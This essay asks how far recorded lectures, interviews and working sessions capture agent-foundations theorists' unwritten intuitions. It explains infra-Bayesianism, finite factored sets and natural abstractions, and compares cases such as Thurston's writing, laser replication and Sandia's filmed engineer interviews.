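# Recorded lectures, podcast interviews and live research sessions as records of a theorist's intuitions in agent foundations

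## Background: the theorists, their written work and the three kinds of recording

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical definitions of agents, goals, beliefs and decisions, and theorems about them. Most of its researchers hope the results will help with AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what people want. The field is small, and one or two people built much of it. Some of their reasons for preferring one definition to another never appeared in a paper. Lectures, podcast interviews and filmed working conversations preserve some of those reasons, but how much they add to the written work is an open question.

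*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) retells for mathematicians a theorem that shows what work in the field is like. FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. To see why, let φ be the statement "both cooperate". Ordinary arithmetic proves that if φ has a proof then φ is true, since each program would find the proof and act on it. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, whenever arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. So both cooperate. Larger questions remain open, including what an agent is. Levine wants definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure in an actual AI system.

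In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025), a researcher in the field, places the work somewhere between mathematics and science. He argues that agents are real things, but that the methods are almost all mathematical and researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. He reads maths books, paces and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt that an experiment was what he needed next. One commenter objects that without experiments nobody can tell an elegant model from a correct one. A reply cites Turing machines and information theory, which came largely from thinking. Whoever is right, theorists for now choose definitions by judging what is natural or promising, and that judgement is worth recording because they have no measurements to guide the choice.

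### Programmes with one architect

A single-architect agenda is a research programme whose aims, definitions and standards come mainly from one person. The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, a survey of technical AI safety, estimates that the equivalent of three full-time researchers work on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, one to ten on John Wentworth's natural abstractions, and 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering neural networks. The whole field of agent foundations is also small. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) describe plans for a conference of about 35 people.

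Small numbers are only part of the explanation. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that extra people add little to an existing programme. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, disagreed about her own programme, which she said had plenty of well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. The later estimate of three researchers fits Soares's view better than hers, though scarce funding or hard mathematics could also explain it. The mathematics is a barrier. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, a discussion thread among category theorists, said that few people could follow some of the frameworks in AI safety.

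One co-author may originate most of the ideas in a joint work. Kosoy's main co-author is Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor. In Appel and Kosoy (2020), *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel reports typing everything up and filling out the proof sketches, and credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems. Appel still calls it a true joint effort. But the sequence is mostly Appel's explanation of Kosoy's ideas, and an interview with Kosoy could differ from it for that reason alone.

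### Three central ideas

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addresses a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probability distribution over what might happen, and updates its confidence in them as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume that the true environment is on the list. That assumption fails for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent and is more complex than anything the agent can compute. Learning theorists call this the nonrealizable setting. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also in the set. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" includes every distribution that fits the pattern, whatever it predicts for the remaining bits. The agent finds the lowest expected reward each policy could get under any distribution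 in the set, then picks the policy for which that minimum is highest. Appel and Kosoy call the imagined adversary who chooses the worst distribution "Murphy". Real environments are seldom adversarial, so the agent usually does better than its guarantee.

Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented finite factored sets in a talk, *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), and a formal paper, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). A partition of a set amounts to a question about its elements, such as "small or large?" or "even or odd?" for the set {0, 1, 2, 3}. A factorization is a collection of questions, called factors, for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. These two questions form a factorization, in which "large" and "odd" pick out 3. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that settles its answer. The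 history of "inner or outer?" (1 and 2 against 0 and 3) contains both factors, while the history of "small or large?" contains only that question. One question comes before another when its history is a proper subset of the other's, so "small or large?" comes before "inner or outer?". Questions whose histories share no factor are orthogonal, the combinatorial counterpart of independence. Judea Pearl's theory of causation also infers time order from statistics, but it requires someone to choose the variables beforehand. Garrabrant wanted to drop that assumption, so he considers every possible partition of the set.

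Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) claims that most systems have a short summary containing nearly everything relevant far away, and that many different kinds of mind would settle on roughly the same summaries. For example, one can predict what a gas will do to the machine around it from its temperature, pressure and volume, without tracking individual molecules. If the hypothesis is true, an AI's concepts would largely match human ones. Wentworth's lecture slides add a quick argument that something like the first claim has to hold fairly often, or science would not work. In the formal version, *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell look for a variable that accounts for all the dependence between the parts of a system and that one can also read off from the parts separately. The bias of a coin is a simple case. Given the bias, two long runs of flips are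 independent, and either run alone reveals the bias closely. Wentworth and Lorell prove that conditions of this kind are both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that one agent's concept translates into another's. Garrabrant's work has since come to overlap with Wentworth's, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page lists a paper on factored spaces by Garrabrant and five co-authors.

### How informal the written work already is

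Much of this work is written up as sequences of posts on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, so a recording adds less than a reader expecting journal papers would think. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists the three opening posts of August 2020 at a combined 82 minutes of reading, with another 153 minutes of proofs in separate posts. There are also more conventional texts. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, recasts part of the theory as a game in which the agent picks an arm of a slot machine and an adversary picks the odds from a set attached to that arm.

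The posts contain much that journals tend to cut. Wentworth wrote a six-month update on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* primarily as a story about his research process and secondarily as a report of results. Garrabrant's talk is also on the forum as an edited transcript, which is recommended there as the best starting point for most readers.

Some posts also explain a definition more carefully than most people could aloud. Appel and Kosoy use a coin to show why a bare set of probability distributions isn't enough. The coin is fair, the agent sees how it lands and says "heads" or "tails", and one of two payment rules applies, but the agent doesn't know which. Under the first rule, matching the coin earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0. Under the second, a coin that lands tails earns 0.5 whatever the agent says, and a coin that lands heads earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying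 "heads". Before the flip, the best plan is to say "tails" regardless, which guarantees an expected 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only what each rule pays from there, either answer earns 1 under one rule and 0 under the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To fix this, the agent also counts what the possibility of tails contributed to its expected payment under each rule, which is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Saying "tails" then guarantees 0.5 again, and saying "heads" only 0.25. So each member of a hypothesis needs an extra number beside its probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still uses that extra term.

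Forum posts can also change after publication. The 2020 introduction now opens with a warning that its notation is obsolete and refers readers to Gelb (2025), *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, another forum sequence, which begins with the motivation. A later comment below the introduction records the kind of change of mind one might look for in an interview. It concerns the "Nirvana trick", a device for problems in which something predicts the agent's behaviour. The trick promises the agent an enormous reward whenever the prediction turns out wrong. Murphy, who minimises the reward, therefore always chooses an environment where the prediction is right. According to the comment, the trick had gone from a "weird hack" to something that follows from the mathematics once the mathematics is made as elegant as possible.

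Still, the posts leave gaps. Kosoy conceded in 2023 that most of the written output was technical and left people confused about the motivation, which she kept having to explain in private. She meant her article to fix that. An interview recorded before the article could add more than one recorded after it, so the date of a recording matters to any comparison. Part of the problem with Wentworth's posts was a lack of rigour, which more conversation would not have fixed. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023) supplies formal proofs for several of his results.

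### Lecture, interview and working session

The recordings differ in who decides what comes next, whether anyone breaks in, and whether the speaker already knows how things turn out.

| Medium | Who sets the order of topics | Interruptions | Is the result known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | The speaker | Audience questions, often few | Yes |
| Interview | Mostly the interviewer | Constant | Yes, apart from plans and guesses |
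| Working session | The participants, following the problem | From a collaborator, if there is one | No |

The recorded lectures include those Kosoy gave to the scholars she mentored. The podcast interviews include Daniel Filan's 2021 interview with Kosoy on AXRP about the infra-Bayesianism posts, and AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). In a live research session, the researcher is trying to solve a problem, so the video includes false starts.

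The three kinds of recording overlap. Garrabrant's talk is a lecture, but five people asked him questions during or just after the short opening part on combinatorics, and some of the most informative passages are his replies.

### Three things people mean by "tacit"

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words. It might stay that way for more than one reason, and Garrabrant's talk has an example of each.

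Sometimes a theorist leaves an intuition unstated because nobody has asked about it. Garrabrant told the audience that factorizations are dual to partitions, roughly what one gets by replacing unions with products in the definition. Andrew Critch pointed out that he was also treating subsets as dual to partitions, which is a different duality. Garrabrant evidently had the distinction ready, because he replied straight away that one can see a partition as the dual of a subset or as something made out of subsets, and that the two views behave differently.

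Sometimes the knowledge is hard to put into words. Garrabrant finds the notion of a factorization "extremely natural" and tries several ways to convey this. He calls it the multiplicative version of a partition, puts the two definitions side by side with a few words changed, and compares the number of factorizations of a set to the Bell numbers, which count its partitions. A listener could check and accept all these parallels and still not share his sense that the concept deserves years of work.

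Sometimes a person has to practise and be corrected. Brendan Fong said that he found partitions easy to come up with and factorizations harder, and asked for tricks. Garrabrant turned to an exercise, which was to find every factorization of a four-element set. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to 4, so there is either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. All the parts of a factor have the same size, so a two-part factor splits the set into pairs. There are three ways to do that, and any two of them form a factorization, which gives three factorizations. The single-factor case brings the total to four. After seeing the answer, Ramana Kumar still asked Garrabrant to check one case against the definition. This is a mild example because the counting rule is easy to write down, but learning to spot a factorization at a glance takes some wrong attempts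 and someone to point out what was wrong with them. A viewer can pause a video to try the exercise, but gets no correction on a mistake the speaker didn't foresee.

### What a recording could add

A remark in a recording can add to a text in seven ways. Written work already has examples of each, so a recording adds something only on points that the text leaves out or explains less clearly.

- Motivation is the reason for wanting a definition or theorem at all. Kosoy's is sweeping. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, then an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI with it is probably misaligned, so every such aspect matters.
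- Provenance is how the theorist actually got to an idea. The infra-Bayesianism sequence began as Appel's plan to tidy Kosoy's scattered earlier posts into one short one.
- Reasons for choosing a formalism explain why the mathematics has the form it has. The coin argument is one, and so is Garrabrant's complaint about variables chosen in advance.
- Heuristics are rules of thumb for picking problems, definitions or next steps. Kosoy starts from plausible assumptions, builds a theory, and counts it as evidence for the assumptions if the theory turns out rich, useful or well connected to other fields.
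- Doubts are the points where the theorist is unsure. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution, and much less able to say whether it will arrive in time.
- Abandoned routes are strictly a part of provenance, but they need separate attention because a finished proof gives its author no occasion to mention them. Appel and Kosoy first tried sets of environments as hypotheses and could find no good way to update them.
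- Forecasts are statements about what the theorist expects to prove or do next. The 2020 introduction promised work on "unrealizable bandits", and Kosoy's thesis on bandits followed in 2024.

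## Why speech might carry what papers leave out: arguments and cases from other fields

The case for consulting recordings at all depends on four claims, and a reader could accept any of them and still reject the next.

1. Experts know more about their work than they write down.
2. Some of the rest comes out when they talk, or when they work in front of other people.
3. A recording preserves what came out.
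4. Someone who watches the recording later can learn it.

Most of the evidence comes from outside agent foundations. The main cases are a topologist's account of his own career, laboratories that tried to copy a laser, and a weapons laboratory that filmed its retiring engineers.

### What experts leave out of their papers

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His example is that most people can recognize a friend's face among a thousand strangers but can't explain how. Polanyi also noted that a witness who can't describe a face can often rebuild it for the police by choosing from pictures of noses, eyes and mouths. The right prompt can draw out some knowledge that seemed impossible to express, although the witness still can't explain how they match a picture to a memory.

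In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that a great deal gets lost when mathematics is written down, even though a proof is supposed to contain everything the reader needs. He lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent line, an instantaneous speed, and the best linear approximation near a point. He remembers having to absorb each one separately and then reconcile it with the others. The differences between them start to disappear when they are translated into precise definitions. People also take in images easily but are bad at turning a spatial idea back into a drawing, so mathematicians have fewer and poorer figures in their papers than in their heads.

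Thurston had a stake in the question because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example when they criticised speculative mathematics, complaining that the full proof of one of his main results never appeared. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who cite his essay often forget he was defending himself. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that Thurston was an extraordinarily powerful mathematician and should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others need. That is a fair criticism of his advice to the profession, but it matters less here, because an unusually powerful mathematician with private ways of thinking is a good comparison for the theorist behind a one-person research programme.

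Thurston's career contains a rough before-and-after comparison. His first subject was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved major theorems quickly and published the most important ones in a conventional, forbidding style, with occasional hints that mystified most readers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field. Thurston's explanation is that the papers were hard for outsiders to get into and that other people saw little credit left to win.

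Thurston did things differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces and hyperbolic geometry. Hardly any topologists knew the background. He wrote that "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". So he wrote notes that tried to convey how he actually thought, and mailed them every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. He also gave many talks, and he was slow to publish proofs of everything he could prove, which left other people room to find their own. The subject flourished, and he concluded that mathematicians had mostly wanted his ways of thinking and needed his proof much less.

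He changed two things at once, so we can't credit the result entirely to the better explanations. Many of those explanations were also in writing. The mailed notes resemble a LessWrong sequence more than a video, which suggests that informal prose can carry much of what formal papers omit. Readers did have trouble with the notes. They typically responded that the notes were beautiful and that a seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

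### Why talk is faster, and for whom

Thurston's argument for speech is mostly about speed. Within a subfield, he writes, one person can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in minutes, while a talk to specialists would take an hour, and a paper would run to 15 or 20 pages and take them hours or days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and make sound effects, and the listener can steer towards whatever they don't follow. Speakers at a talk are stiffer and often stick to an outline, and their audiences are bad at asking the questions most people have. If he is right, a filmed conversation preserves a better form of mathematical speech than a filmed lecture does, although someone other than the viewer steered it.

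His figure of a few minutes also applies only to two people who already share most of the background. At a 1980 workshop at Bowdoin College, Thurston could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand them. Other parts were quick for the analysts and slow for the topologists. For many parts, nobody there had the background to follow in less than an hour. A remark that settles a question for Alex Appel, after years of work with Kosoy, might therefore not help a newcomer to infra-Bayesianism. The newcomer is more like the people Thurston describes at an average colloquium, who may be lost within five minutes and sit silently through the other 55.

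### The laser builders

Thurston was writing from memory about his own work. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied a case where success is easier to check, because it meant building a laser that worked. He followed the spread of the TEA laser, a small, fairly cheap high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

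Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that learned to build a working one had been in contact with a laboratory that had already done it. They visited and telephoned, often going back after a failure. In four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped, somebody worked at the other laboratory for a while. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both failed.

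Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you've done it and never enough to let anyone else do it. But the builders also had gaps in their own understanding. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of the lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode, which has too much inductance for the laser to work if it is long. People who worked from a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and their lasers failed. Those who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold it up close to the electrode.

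Experts could also pass on worries that turned out to be unnecessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found the machining impossible. Another British group succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

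A camera in a working laboratory would have recorded the metal frame even if nobody in the room knew why it mattered. An interview with the builder could easily have missed it, because builders mention what they believe is important. Theorists have no apparatus to film, but a recording can still capture steps they wouldn't think to report, such as trying a small example first, though only if they work aloud or on a whiteboard.

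### Weapons designers on film

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they used the history of the weapons' spread and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them. If design stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, become uninvented. A country that wanted them again would be closer to reinventing them than copying them.

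Their summary for The Independent includes a story about underestimating this kind of skill. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists hadn't foreseen. The designers also insisted that computer codes could not replace human judgement. Their testimony is weaker evidence than the history, since designers have an interest in being hard to replace.

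Filmed interviews with designers could preserve only some of their tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the pair's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated explicitly. If nobody can formulate some of it, an interview has no obvious way to record that part.

According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, which summarises a 1994 magazine report, all three American nuclear weapons design laboratories were already videotaping many of their activities, and that summer Sandia National Laboratories became the first to film interviews with its weapons engineers on a large scale. By then, underground testing had ended and the engineers were getting old.

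Sandia National Laboratories interviewed its engineers for almost exactly the things one would want from a theorist. According to the laboratory's own description, reproduced in Beardsworth (1996), *TECH NUGGET–Knowledge Preservation*, each engineer chose two colleagues to join the interview, since the conversation jogged memories and gave some check on accuracy. Interviews lasted from 2 to 18 hours, in two-hour sessions. The interviewers asked how many solutions people had proposed to a problem, why one had won and why others had failed. They often asked for the engineer's best ideas that no one would listen to. Sandia also filmed panels of up to eight people in front of an audience that could join in. Keith Johnstone, who ran many of the sessions, explained in Sandia's *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge* that the aim was to learn why people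 had done things the way they did, as well as what they had done.

Kevin McMahon, Gordon Appel and John Whitley report in *Knowledge Preservation for Repository Systems* (2014) that almost all the retired engineers cared less about technical details than about approaches that had worked, unpleasant surprises, and tricks they wished they had learned sooner. By the early 2000s, Sandia had more than 1,500 hours of these accounts.

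Hardly anyone watched the video. McMahon and his co-authors write that it sat on servers "available but unused" for over a decade because finding anything useful was slow and tedious. That is surprising, since the team had promised the participants that new engineers would be able to get at the material from their desks. By 1996 Sandia had software that matched a keyword to the transcript and started the video within two minutes of the spoken word, but this evidently didn't solve the problem. In 2012 Sandia had retirees go through the tapes and pick out clips of five to ten minutes, each with its own keywords, for an internal site that works like YouTube.

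None of Sandia's public accounts reports a test of whether engineers learned anything from watching the interviews. Nearly all the video is classified, so a test could exist out of public view. The 2014 account describes the clip site as in use but gives no figures. Slides from a 2019 talk, *Knowledge Management and Preservation in Selected Long-Term Activities*, show clips with dozens of views each, but the screen is a mock-up about imaginary weapons. For a later Sandia collection, on nuclear energy and waste, Sandia Lab News reports about 2,000 visits a month from 180 employees, or roughly 11 each. Employees use this collection more than they used the original tapes, but a visit could be someone looking up a slide rather than watching a video.

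Sandia has perhaps the most experience of any organisation in filming tacit knowledge, but it also kept teaching in person and did not treat film as a substitute for meeting the expert. McMahon and colleagues describe about 80 classes on nuclear weapons, in which more than 250 instructors teach over 1,500 students a year. Wherever possible, the people who did the original work teach the older systems. A separate programme for early-career staff lasts eleven months and includes one-on-one meetings with senior engineers.

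### Learning from a screen

Samo Burja's *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer* (2019) is much more hopeful about what viewers can learn. Burja argues that before cheap video, a learner had to be near a skilled person, and a craft could die out if its master trained no one. Few people can work out a difficult skill alone, but many can learn one by watching and imitating. Online video therefore partly reproduces the relation between master and apprentice for anyone with an internet connection and a search engine.

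His leading example is Julius Yego, a Kenyan javelin thrower who couldn't find a coach and studied recordings of the Norwegian champion Andreas Thorkildsen. Yego won the world championship in 2015. But by Burja's dates, he got a coach about six months before the 2012 Olympics, so he could have had about three years of coaching before he won the title. Video seems to have helped him a great deal, but it's hard to know how much of his later success it explains. We also can't tell from one champion how many other people watched Thorkildsen and didn't improve.

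A javelin throw is also easy to see. Burja claims only that video transmits "visually apparent" tacit knowledge, yet his examples of tacit knowledge include assessing a startup and solving problems quickly, where most of the skill isn't visible. Research has the same difficulty. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who has filmed himself studying and working, wrote in *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship* (2023) that people can learn many skills from explainer videos or books, but that it is hard to become a good researcher or designer that way.

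Matuschak's recordings appear in Parker Conley's *The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject* (2024), a LessWrong post that collects videos of experts at work. Conley uses Burja's definition of tacit knowledge. He thinks cooking and housekeeping have already benefited from video and wonders whether research, programming and mathematics could be next.

The rules for submitting a video are loose. The video should communicate something words alone can't properly teach, and be hard to find with one or two casual searches. The contributor gives a title, a link and some reason to believe the person on screen is good at what they do. Conley tells people not to let that last requirement stop them, because the shortage is of "quantity, not quality". The mathematics entries include Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, thinking about problems in real time.

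These rules select for reputation and obscurity, and don't require evidence that anyone learned anything, although some entries mention it. A friend of Conley's built a deck by following one of the playlists, and a viewer of a cooking course learned which salt to use when. Conley feels he learned something about business communication from recordings of a charity's board meetings. The finished deck is the most convincing evidence of the three, but watching Gowers produces no close equivalent. Psychologists' experiments on learning by watching give better evidence than a list of recommendations can.

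### Questions nobody can put to a recording

Someone watching a video can't ask questions or be corrected when they misunderstand. In Collins's study, this kind of exchange seems to have mattered most. Laboratories made a visit, built a laser that failed, and then went back or telephoned with a specific problem. Even unusually detailed instructions didn't remove the need to ask questions. One American group, working from an article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes out of graphite instead of aluminium.

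The reply is that much of what papers leave out is missing only because nobody asked about it. The rule about the capacitor lead can be stated in one sentence once somebody knows it. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied Western attempts to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire made some twenty years earlier. He stresses personal contact between scientists, but also suggests that adding a little to experimental reports could help others reproduce the findings. If so, an interviewer who asks the right question can record much of what a visitor would have learned, so later viewers don't have to ask.

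But the interviewer has to know what to ask. Some of the laser scientists kept their secrets by answering every question truthfully and volunteering nothing, which worked because visitors didn't know which details mattered. Al Chabai, a retired field tester, conducted most of the interviews for a documentary about nuclear testing (Sandia Lab News, 2016). The film-maker did some herself and said she didn't know enough to ask the questions he did.

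For Sandia's later training videos, Davis-Sneddon (2010), in *Video Streaming and Archiving Tools for use in Knowledge Preservation*, advises producers to build questions around the answer they need, write out a possible answer, and coach the expert to be brief. This probably makes a more watchable video than an 18-hour conversation, but it is a poor way to learn something the producer didn't already know.

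So a well-informed interviewer can fill many of the gaps in a text, but can't correct someone who misunderstands the recording years later. The reply also favours speech over writing less strongly than it first seems to, because readers of a forum post can question the author in the comments, and later readers can see the answers. Agent foundations researchers have always had this option. An interview adds someone who can keep asking questions for two hours and can tell when an answer was evasive.

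### From lasers to mathematics

Collins believed that his argument covered theory as well as experiment. He wrote that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules, and he illustrated this with school algebra. A pupil has to grasp that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, and that it can stand for anything but must stay fixed within one problem. Nobody could list every such rule. You can sensibly say that a teacher taught you to solve equations in a particular week, but not that the teacher taught you to use symbols that week.

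He is probably right about algebra, but a reader with a mathematics degree learned to use symbols long before opening a post on infra-Bayesianism, so a recording doesn't have to teach that skill. Collins also argued in his later work that much tacit knowledge belongs to a community and that individuals draw on it by taking part, as Taber (2013) explains in a review. An interview with one person seems unlikely to pass on that kind of knowledge, and an agenda with about three researchers doesn't offer much of a community to join.

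Collins admitted that lasers suited his thesis unusually well. The field was new, so scientists hadn't learned its tricks during their training, and much of the skill was embodied in objects he could see. Surveys had suggested that theorists weren't aware of learning much through informal channels. Collins replied that people can fail to notice an important source of knowledge. That's true, but it makes the claim hard to test in theoretical fields.

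Mathematical writing seems to work better than writing about lasers. Thurston's readers complained that one section took them three weeks, but they were working out the details. A stuck reader can check each attempt against the proof, whereas a circuit diagram didn't show that the length of a lead mattered. Thurston also thought that documents in geometry often reflected people's thinking badly, and he had the impression that they came much closer in some more algebraic areas. By that standard, finite factored sets should do fairly well on paper, since the definitions are short and a reader can try them on a set of four elements. Infra-Bayesianism may do less well, because it uses convex sets, which are more useful to draw.

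Agent foundations looks most like Thurston's second subject in that its background is not standard and much of it started out in one person's head. That makes Thurston's kind of explanation valuable, whether spoken or written, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the explanation has worked. Collins could tell that a laboratory had learned to build the laser because the laser worked. A student of factored sets can show that they have understood a theorem by proving it, but there is no such check on whether they have acquired Garrabrant's sense of which definitions are natural. The closest check is whether they go on to propose good definitions of their own. That could take years to find out, and for a while Garrabrant might be one of the few people able to judge.

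## Recorded lectures compared with the written versions

Lecturers mostly decide in advance what to say, so a lecture probably differs less from a paper than an interview does. How much a lecture adds to the written work also depends on what the theorist has already written. Garrabrant published a complete formal paper on finite factored sets. Kosoy has written up her agenda in pieces, some very short. Wentworth never finished the posts that were supposed to cover the material in his videos.

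### Kosoy's courses

*Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* is a playlist of 24 lectures that Kosoy gave to her winter 2024 group in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Her forum profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*, dates the post to 27 October 2024.

Infra-Bayesianism first appears in a title in lecture twelve. The first lecture is about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Several of the next lectures are named after difficulties with such agents. One is nonrealizability, the problem that the true environment may not be among those the agent considers. Three are about traps, mistakes an agent can never undo, which make it unsafe to learn by trying everything once. Students therefore meet problems that infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve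 before they reach the theory itself. Learnability and bandits come next, followed by five lectures mostly on Newcombian problems, in which something predicts what the agent will do. The course ends with instrumental reward functions, two lectures on "infra-Bayesian haggling" (algorithms for settings with several agents), and bounded inductive rationality.

The 2020 posts get to the mathematics much faster. The lectures look like a good remedy for the confusion about motivation that Kosoy has acknowledged, but they aren't the only one. A later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, apparently by Kosoy, still calls that article the best overview and the videos a complementary teaching resource. Brittany Gelb has since written one post on why Bayesianism is inadequate for alignment and another on learnability, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For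 Worst-Case Robustness* cites both.

Some lectures have a full written counterpart. Kosoy announced her bandit results in May 2024, so her scholars probably heard about them first, but anyone can now read the thesis. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites it along with a 75-page journal article and a conference paper that she published later. The last lecture covers a theory that other researchers set out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). They reject a common demand in learning theory, that an agent's total regret (the reward it loses compared with the best alternative) must grow more slowly than time. They find it implausible that rational agents should have to randomize to meet this demand, and point out that minimizing regret can mean minimizing the reward an agent actually gets. Kosoy's programme relies heavily on regret guarantees, so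 her lecture is a natural place to look for her view of the objection.

Other work has no full write-up. The comment on the 2023 article lists new publications separately from developments that Kosoy had only summarized in short forum notes. If a lecture covers one of those developments, it is probably the fullest account available.

Kosoy also names two notable omissions. One is metacognitive agents, roughly agents that reason about their own thinking, which she covers in an older recorded talk. The other is infra-Bayesian physicalism, her attempt to describe the world without giving the agent's point of view a special status. The second lecture is partly about "the problem of privilege", but her most developed answer to it is in the written work.

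The students in the room also had advantages over people who watch the videos. Kosoy notes below her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* that she keeps using it with her MATS scholars. Other readers can follow the list, but without her mentoring. She has also apologized for the videos' poor sound.

Kosoy (2025) released a second course, *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers*, on 1 October 2025. Statistical learning theory studies how much data a learner needs before it does well on cases it hasn't seen. Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint helped organize the course for people who want to work on Kosoy's agenda but lack the background. The lecture notes and homework are online, and the videos include discussions of the homework. A viewer can attempt a problem and then watch other people go over it. This helps more than Garrabrant's exercise on the four-element set,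 although the discussions only correct mistakes that those students happened to make. Textbooks cover this standard subject well, and the course reveals Kosoy's own thinking mainly through her choice of the parts she believes a new researcher needs.

### Atoms to Agents

Wentworth recorded six videos, about six hours in total, in a day at a whiteboard with Eli Tyre asking questions. He would like something for minds similar to "NAND to Tetris", a course in which students build a computer from simple logic gates up to a working game. It would start from physics and go through biology and evolution. In *Atoms to Agents Proto-Lectures*, he says his videos don't even quite aspire to be that yet.

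Wentworth had planned to cover the same ground in a sequence of posts, but he reports in *From Atoms To Agents* (johnswentworth, 2023) that it "never came together" and that the lectures contain most of the intended material. The sequence page lists five posts, whose titles concern chaos, information theory, maximum entropy distributions and heat engines. The two on heat engines predate the plan. None of the five is about biology or minds, which take up roughly half of the videos. Wentworth has written about some of the later topics elsewhere, but the videos are the main record of how he would put the ideas together.

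Wentworth's order is close to the reverse of Kosoy's. She starts with an idealized agent and asks what is wrong with it. He starts with two properties of physics, locality and symmetry, and then turns to chaos, which destroys most information about a system but leaves conserved quantities. Next he asks what makes two collections of atoms at different times the same object, or copies of one object, since evolution needs things that copy themselves. He then introduces the parts of an agent one at a time. Membranes separate an inside from an outside, and the genome provides a durable blueprint. Actions come to depend on observations. A chemical system with two stable states can serve as a memory, and an organism that consistently trades one resource for another at the same rate behaves as if it had prices. Language and a model of oneself come last. Each part can be found in a biology or economics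 textbook, but the sequence shows viewers which ones Wentworth thinks an explanation of agency has to include.

Wentworth warns that the result is unpolished, full of guesswork and missing big pieces. Much of it is probably wrong, he writes, but "wrong in ways that illuminate what answers would even look like". That is a reasonable defence of a rough draft, since a mistaken account of how memory evolved can still show that memory needs an explanation. But the warning covers all six hours equally, so it doesn't help a newcomer separate established biology from his own conjectures. Garrabrant was more careful about this in his formal paper, where he put the speculation in a final section and warned that some of those ideas would very likely turn out to be dead ends.

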